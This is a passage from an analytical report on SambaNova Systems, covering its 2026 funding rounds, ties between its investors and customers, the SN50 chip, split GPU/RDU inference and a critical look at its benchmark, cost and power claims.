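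It also did not disclose a valuation. The usual figure of about $2 billion comes from an investor who spoke to The Information. 董's *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍* summarizes that report in Chinese. As a rough check, if Intel's planned $15 million investment was to buy about 0.8% of the company, the whole company was worth about $1.9 billion. The percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be well above or below that, but the estimate is compatible with the investor's number.

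In June, Vista and Cambium launched a company, Vector Core Compute, to rent out inference from SambaNova's machines. Vista Equity Partners (2026) announced that a $3.5 billion "compute commitment to SambaNova" backed the new cloud. The cloud uses disaggregated inference, which runs prefill and decode on different machines. Nvidia GPUs handle prefill, SambaNova's older SN40 chips handle decode, and Intel processors direct the work. The first site, in Los Angeles, was already running. Sites in Chicago, Seattle and Phoenix were in development, and Vista and Cambium planned to reach more than 50 US metropolitan areas. Liang called the cloud the largest commercial deployment in SambaNova's history.

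The $3.5 billion commitment is a promise to buy, and SambaNova can record revenue only as it delivers the machines or services. The announcement did not give the period, the minimum purchases or the conditions for canceling. Spread evenly, the commitment would be $700 million a year over five years, or $350 million a year over ten. SambaNova also has to build the systems, and its chips use HBM, which was in short supply. Vector Core Compute has to open its sites and find enough customers to pay for them.

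Five weeks after the launch, on July 8, SambaNova announced the first close of a $1 billion Series F led by the investment firm General Atlantic, meaning that some investors had completed their purchases while the round stayed open to others. The investors valued the company at $11 billion including the new cash, or $10 billion without it. That was about five times the reported February valuation and more than six times what Intel had reportedly considered paying.

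SambaNova's valuation rose fivefold in five months without a comparable improvement in its technology. Dina (2026), in *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation*, attributed the rise largely to investors' eagerness to back any credible alternative to Nvidia. Yet Nvidia's share of the inference chip market had risen in recent years, to 74%, according to an estimate by The Information that 董 reported.

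SambaNova's rival Cerebras had just gone public when that estimate appeared. SambaNova's July announcement did not mention a stock market listing. A listing would require the company to publish audited revenue, which would show how much of the $3.5 billion had turned into sales.

### Investors who are also customers

Several of SambaNova's investors are also its customers or have ties to them. Vista and Cambium led the Series E and then founded the company that placed SambaNova's largest known order. Vista also secured early access to the new cloud for the more than 90 software companies it owns or invests in. Intel is a shareholder, supplies processors for the cloud and is also a SambaNova customer, according to 董. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the 2021 round, and SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecommunications company, was the first customer for the SN50.

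SambaNova co-founder Christopher Ré also co-founded Together AI, Vector Core Compute's first commercial customer. Together AI runs openly available models for other companies and processes over 400 trillion tokens a month. Vista's announcement identified only Together's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, as a co-founder. It also quoted Tan, as Intel's chief executive, praising the project, but did not mention that he chaired SambaNova.

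Such ties are common among technology startups and do not make the orders fictitious, but they weaken the orders as evidence that SambaNova's machines are better than the alternatives. A buyer that owns shares in SambaNova benefits not only from the machines but also from any rise in the company's value that its order causes. For example, an investor with 5% of SambaNova would have gained about $400 million on paper as the company's value rose from $2 billion to $10 billion.

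The financing is not entirely circular, however. The commitment is ten times the size of the entire Series E, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere, ultimately from people who pay for inference. Together AI has many such customers. New investors also supported the July price, since neither General Atlantic nor Capital Group, both large investors in the Series F, was among the investors SambaNova had named in February.

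JPMorganChase perhaps provides the most useful evidence of any customer, because it is not on either of the 2026 investor lists. In July the bank chose SambaNova's SN40 and SN50 systems to run AI in its own data centers, which is close to the private installation Liang had been selling in 2023. Darrin Alves, the bank's infrastructure chief, said in SambaNova's announcement that he was "looking forward to testing" the systems' speed and security, which suggests that the bank chose them before it had much experience using them daily.

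On October 27, SambaNova announced that Oracle, Liang's former employer, planned to deploy SN50 racks in its cloud for AI labs. On the same day, Oracle said it would offer Google's AI chips (Oracle, 2026). It also agreed to install Cerebras computers from 2027 (Dina, 2026). SambaNova will therefore have to compete for users inside Oracle's cloud.

A week later, SambaNova announced that the server maker Supermicro would develop SN50 racks to work alongside Nvidia GPUs. The CODEW's *Hardware Watch* (2026) reports a target of 10,000 chips. Reaching that target depends on how many racks data center operators order from Supermicro.

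The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which provides computing for academic research, already used SambaNova's systems. In November it decided to triple its installation with support from a $5 million National Science Foundation award, SambaNova announced. The order is much smaller than Vector Core Compute's commitment, but it came from a customer that already knew the machines.

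## The SN50 chip and the founders' case for fast inference, 2025 to 2026

SoftBank, Oracle and Supermicro based their plans on the SN50, which SambaNova announced in February 2026. "AI is no longer a contest to build the biggest model," Liang said in the press release (SambaNova, 2026). In his view, the race was now to fill data centers with AI agents that answer instantly and cheaply enough to make a profit.

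In 2024 he had considered ever-larger models unsustainable. The case for the SN50 did not depend on that forecast, and SambaNova advertised the chip in the same release for models with more than 10 trillion weights. His argument was now about the cost of running models, which grows with every answer, while training a model is a one-time expense. According to NowPrice's *SambaNova CEO*, he told Bloomberg around the launch of Vector Core Compute that inference had become the biggest cost challenge in enterprise AI.

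Liang also said in Bloomberg Intelligence's *SambaNova CEO Liang on Powering AI Efficiently* (2025) that "the world's now flipped to inference — and it's limited by power." He said SambaNova could deliver four times the output of Blackwell, Nvidia's then-current GPU generation, with the same energy. If a building cannot get more power, its owner can sell more tokens only by using less energy per token. At the time, SambaNova's air-cooled racks drew about 10 kilowatts each, little enough for many existing buildings to supply.

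He connects this with national control of AI, the selling point of the sovereign clouds that run on SambaNova's chips. Web Summit's *The new diplomacy of the AI chip wars* summarizes a talk in which he paired efficient inference with data sovereignty. This control covers the data and the operation of the machines, but the supply of chips still depends on SambaNova, which designs them in California, and TSMC, which makes them and is based in Taiwan.

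### Olukotun and Ré on efficiency

Olukotun still argues that the hardware should match the model. In his October 2025 interview with TWIML, he described fusing an entire decoder block, one of the repeated layers of a language model. He said the hardware used up to 90% of its HBM bandwidth. Engineers took about a week to adapt the software to a new model, but he called the compiler the hardest part of the whole effort.

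He also said the approach has a weakness, because SambaNova's compiler plans a program's layout in advance and models are becoming harder to predict. His examples were mixtures of experts and conversations of different lengths. Olukotun's research group is therefore working on dataflow chips that can adjust as they run. It is also using AI agents to build compilers for new hardware, which is difficult because a language model's training data contains no example programs for a new chip.

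Olukotun has also signed a ten-year plan for AI hardware with 29 co-authors, some of them from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. In the plan, *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) set a target of a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or a doubling every year. They wrote that moving data now takes more energy than calculating with it, and proposed stacking memory and processors in three dimensions, a bigger change than anything in the SN50. They wanted governments to give more researchers access to computing power, and called for formal verification and monitoring to make AI more trustworthy. They also asked for transparent benchmarks that favor no type of hardware, an area where SambaNova has a limited record.

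"We've been given a machine that turns energy into intelligence," Ré wrote in a May 2025 blog post, quoted by guynich (2025) in *Hazy Research*. His group then tried to measure how efficiently models do this. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divided a model's accuracy by the power it drew while answering. They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, on about a million questions that each needed a single answer. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

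Together, the small models could answer 88.7% of the questions only if each question went to the model that handled it best. The best single model averaged 71.4%. Reaching 88.7% would therefore require a nearly perfect router, and SambaNova's researchers had found it hard to predict the best model for a prompt.

These results are awkward for a company that sells data center hardware, because data centers need fewer chips if laptops can answer most questions. In *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), which Ré co-wrote, agents on personal devices came within 3.2 percentage points of cloud accuracy and cut the fees for cloud models about 800-fold, although the user still has to buy and power the device. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), Saad-Falcon and Narayan, two members of Ré's group, called the future of inference "hybrid by design, local by default". That would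 leave the cloud with the hardest work, such as the long agent jobs on large models that SambaNova designed the SN50 for. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that data center chips were at least 1.4 times as efficient as local ones when both ran the same model.

### What changed in the SN50

| | SN40L | SN50 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak compute, 16-bit numbers | 640 trillion operations per second | 1,600 trillion |
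| Peak compute, 8-bit numbers | no faster 8-bit mode | 3,200 trillion |
| SRAM | 520 MB | 432 MB |
| HBM | 64 GB | 64 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.84 TB/s |
| Most chips that can work as one system | 16 | 256 |

Most of these figures come from SambaNova's *Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU) Chip*, and the SN50's bandwidth comes from The Next Platform. SambaNova's claim of five times the compute compares 8-bit numbers on the new chip with 16-bit numbers on the old one. With 16-bit numbers on both, the new chip has 2.5 times the compute. The datasheet from SambaNova (2026) lists a 5-nanometer manufacturing process, the same as for the SN40L, although The Next Platform estimated 3 nanometers. XPU.pub's *New Funding and Chip Whisk SambaNova to its Next Stage* notes that staying at 5 nanometers made the chip cheaper to develop.

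Since decode is memory-bound, the extra compute does little when the chip is serving only a few users. The SN50 can do about 1,740 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. With 8-bit weights, decode needs only two operations per byte for each user, so arithmetic would become the limit only at around 870 simultaneous users. The added compute helps most in prefill, which SambaNova now recommends giving to GPUs, and in serving many users at once. XPU.pub reports that the chip can also store weights in 4 bits. This saves memory bandwidth but does not speed up the arithmetic.

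Because each chip's bandwidth hardly changed, the SN50 gets most of its added decoding speed from linking more chips. Each chip has direct Ethernet links to the other seven in its node and two more links to switches that connect the nodes. SambaNova's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk by its chief architect, Raghu Prabhakar, puts the network bandwidth at 2 terabytes per second per chip, slightly more than the HBM bandwidth.

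The chips can share a model in two ways. Tensor parallelism spreads each matrix multiplication over all of them, and they exchange partial results at every step. In SambaNova's test of tensor-parallel matrix multiplication on real SN50s, groups of 8, 16 and 32 chips all reached at least 70% of their peak compute. The test did not cover a complete model.

In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts of a mixture-of-experts model, so the traffic between chips changes with every token. One method sends each token only to the chips that hold its experts, which uses less bandwidth but makes the traffic uneven. The other sends every token to all the chips, and each chip discards the tokens it does not need. This creates more traffic, but the transfer can start before the router has chosen the experts.

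### How much of the bandwidth reaches the model

SambaNova describes the efficiency of such a system by its Model Bandwidth Utilization (MBU), a measure that engineers at MosaicML, part of the software company Databricks, had introduced. It is the share of the peak memory bandwidth that moves weights and KV cache during decode. The rest goes unused while chips wait for each other, or moves other data. MBU turns the decode ceiling into an estimate of actual speed:

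tokens per second for each user ≈ installed bandwidth × MBU ÷ bytes read per step

In each step, the system normally generates one token for every user it is serving. SambaNova modeled this process for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, using a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an output of about 1,000. The first, third and fifth columns below are SambaNova's figures, and the others are calculated from them and each chip's bandwidth of 1.84 terabytes per second.

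| Chips | Installed bandwidth | MBU | Usable bandwidth | Tokens per second per user | Data read per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 118 TB/s | 51% | 60 TB/s | 200 | 300 GB |
| 128 | 236 TB/s | 44% | 104 TB/s | 300 | 345 GB |
| 256 | 471 TB/s | 45% | 212 TB/s | 500 | 424 GB |

Going from 64 to 256 chips increases usable bandwidth 3.5-fold but speed per user only 2.5-fold, so the larger system must read more data per step. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, or 37 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The amounts in the last column are much larger, which suggests that the modeled system serves many users at once, whose tokens need different experts, and that the largest system serves the most users.

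SambaNova does not give the number of users, and the hardware needed per token depends on it. If the number stays the same, four times as many chips produce 2.5 times as many tokens, so each token needs 60% more hardware. If the number rises by 60% or more, each token needs no extra hardware.

A high MBU alone does not make a chip fast either. At 45%, an SN50 delivers about 0.83 terabytes per second of useful bandwidth. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and would match that with an MBU of just over 10%. The SN50's advantage depends on how much useful bandwidth grows as chips are added. ServeTheHome's *SambaNova's SN50 RDU for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes slides in which GPUs reached a limit of about 30 terabytes per second of useful bandwidth, while 512 SN50s exceeded 350. SambaNova prepared the figures for both the GPUs and the SN50s, and its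 DeepSeek-R1 results for large groups of SN50s are projections.

### Splitting inference between GPUs and RDUs

In April 2026, SambaNova and Intel announced the disaggregated design that Vector Core Compute uses, according to SambaNova. The GPUs send the KV cache over the network to the RDUs, and Intel's Xeon processors run the tools that agents use.

SambaNova analyzed six configurations of large models and found that decode took 75% to 97% of the inference time. The highest share came from a single request on an Nvidia B300. If decode takes 75% of the time, a chip that decodes five times as fast makes the whole request only 2.5 times as fast, compared with about 4.5 times if decode takes 97%. An agent also spends time searching files or running tests, which faster decoding does not shorten.

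In July 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested a system that used four Nvidia H200 GPUs for prefill and 16 SN50s for decode. It ran MiniMax M2.7, a model SambaNova's customers use for coding. Mann's *Intel-backed AI chip startup SambaNova breathes new life into aging Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that the system generated 763 tokens per second with a 10,000-token prompt. SambaNova's *SN50 Runs the Fastest MiniMax Speeds in the World* (2026) gives speeds of up to 850 tokens per second for short contexts and over 450 for long ones. Speed normally drops like this as the KV cache grows.

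Mann describes the result as several times faster than services that run the model on GPUs alone. The test shows that the split works and gives one user very fast answers, even with older GPUs. But a commercial service usually serves many people from the same machine, which slows the answers each person gets. A demonstration does not have to share the machine this way, so part of the lead may come from how the operators set up their systems.

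SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the InferenceX benchmark, tested one SN50 rack with the same model later that month. SambaNova published the results in *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026). With all 16 chips working on the same answer, the rack generated about 800 tokens per second. When two groups of eight chips each ran their own copy of the model, each user got about 400 tokens per second.

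Two users at 400 tokens per second get the same total as one user at 800, so the second setting produces more only if each group serves more users at a time. SambaNova said its output per chip was "starting to approach" the B200's best, so the B200 was still ahead in this test for an operator who cares mainly about tokens per chip. The case for the SN50 is strongest where customers pay extra for speed.

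Neither test shows how the SN50 handles the largest models. The 16 chips in a rack have about a terabyte of HBM, which fits roughly a trillion 8-bit weights but leaves no room for a KV cache. A model with 10 trillion 8-bit weights would need at least 157 chips, or about half as many with 4-bit weights. SambaNova promised in July to demonstrate 128 chips over the following months, but its September figures for 128 and 256 chips were still modeled.

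### Claims about speed, cost and power

When SambaNova announced the SN50, it claimed the chip's top speed was five times that of competing chips. The claim compares 895 tokens per second for one user on the SN50 with 184 on the B200, both running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 8-bit weights. The B200 figure came from InferenceX. The Next Platform described the SN50's results as SambaNova's modeling and could not tell how many chips SambaNova had assumed.

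Reading 70 gigabytes of weights 895 times a second takes 63 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the full bandwidth of 34 SN50s. At 50% memory bandwidth utilization, it would take 68. Speculative decoding could reduce the number of chips, but without it the claimed speed would require a system of several racks rather than a single chip. The MiniMax tests used a different model, so they cannot confirm the factor of five. They do support the more general claim that SambaNova's systems can serve a single user faster than GPUs usually do.

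The cost claim has less support. SambaNova advertised costs three times lower than with GPUs, but according to a footnote, it calculated that number from output per chip, averaged over three models. Output per chip translates into cost only if the price of each chip is known, and Tom's Hardware noted that SambaNova had not published one. The SN50's advantage in output per chip also varies with speed. By SambaNova's figures for the Llama model, the SN50 matches the B200 at 33 tokens per second per user and produces 25 times as much at 184. At 184, its maximum speed, the B200 can serve very few users.

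The SN50's advantage in energy per token varies over the same range. A rack of 16 SN50s draws about 20 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip including its share of the other equipment. A B200 draws up to about one kilowatt, not counting its server. Since the chips use similar amounts of power, any energy saving has to come from generating more tokens per chip. On SambaNova's figures, the SN50 would save no energy at the slow end but could use less than a tenth as much per token at the fast end. The fourfold advantage Liang claimed for the previous generation is plausible at some speeds and wrong at others. SambaNova's accounts of the two MiniMax tests include no power readings, and the four H200s used in the first test would add to its total power use.

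The lower power per rack is useful in any case. The Next Platform reports that SambaNova can limit a rack to between 15 and 20 kilowatts with a small loss of speed, and cool it with air. An operator with an older building may therefore be able to install SN50s without rebuilding it, whereas Nvidia's newest GPUs, the Rubin generation, need liquid cooling.

### Old memory and new competitors

The most disputed part of the design is its use of HBM2E, an older kind of HBM. The Next Platform describes this as a step back from the HBM3 in the SN40L, although SambaNova's chip page lists HBM2E for both. Liang told The Next Platform that overlapping computation and communication made the newest memory unnecessary. Using HBM2E also kept SambaNova out of the competition for HBM3E, which many AI chips need.

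His technical argument is only partly right. Overlap raises the MBU but not a chip's peak bandwidth. SambaNova compensates by using more chips, which raises the system's cost and the load on its network. The supply argument may not hold for long either. ServeTheHome warns that manufacturers are already reducing production of HBM2E, and the 10,000 chips Supermicro is planning for would need 640,000 gigabytes of it. SambaNova could protect itself by buying a large stock early. It could also move its next chip to newer memory, but it would then have to join the queue it has avoided so far.

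Nvidia has its own hardware for decode. According to The Next Platform, it agreed to pay $20 billion for Groq's technology and much of its staff. In spring 2026 it presented its LPX racks, which are based on Groq's designs. Nvidia can now sell both halves of a split system and tune them to work together.

SambaNova replies that, unlike Groq's earlier chips, its own do not depend on SRAM alone. DeepSeek-R1's weights, at 8 bits each, fit in the HBM of 11 SN50s. Storing them only in SRAM would take more than 1,500 chips with as much SRAM as an SN50. HBM's larger capacity matters most for large models and long contexts. For smaller models, SRAM's much higher bandwidth can make up for the extra chips.

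Sacra considers Cerebras, which builds wafer-sized processors, SambaNova's closest competitor. Cerebras has partnered with AMD to divide inference in the same way, so that AMD's hardware processes the prompts and Cerebras's generates the answers. Amazon's cloud business also has a split system, according to Mann. SambaNova therefore has to compete on the speed and price of its decode chips, since buyers can get split systems elsewhere.

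Few public results yet allow a comparison. On July 30 SambaNova said it looked forward to taking part in the official InferenceX benchmark, which tracks speed and output per chip across suppliers. Its September summary of the Hot Chips talk cited only the two MiniMax tests as evidence from complete systems.

It is also unclear how many customers have received the chip, which SambaNova had promised to deliver in the second half of 2026. *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI* (Blake, 2026) describes JPMorganChase as deploying both generations, but Oracle's installation as still to come. Nexithon Technologies reported that Supermicro gave no price or shipping date when it announced its racks in November. Two weeks later, Intel and SambaNova showed SN50s decoding alongside Intel's D-Series GPUs at a supercomputing conference, according to *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads*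 (Peddie, 2026). The hardware therefore works in demonstrations, and with GPUs from more than one supplier.
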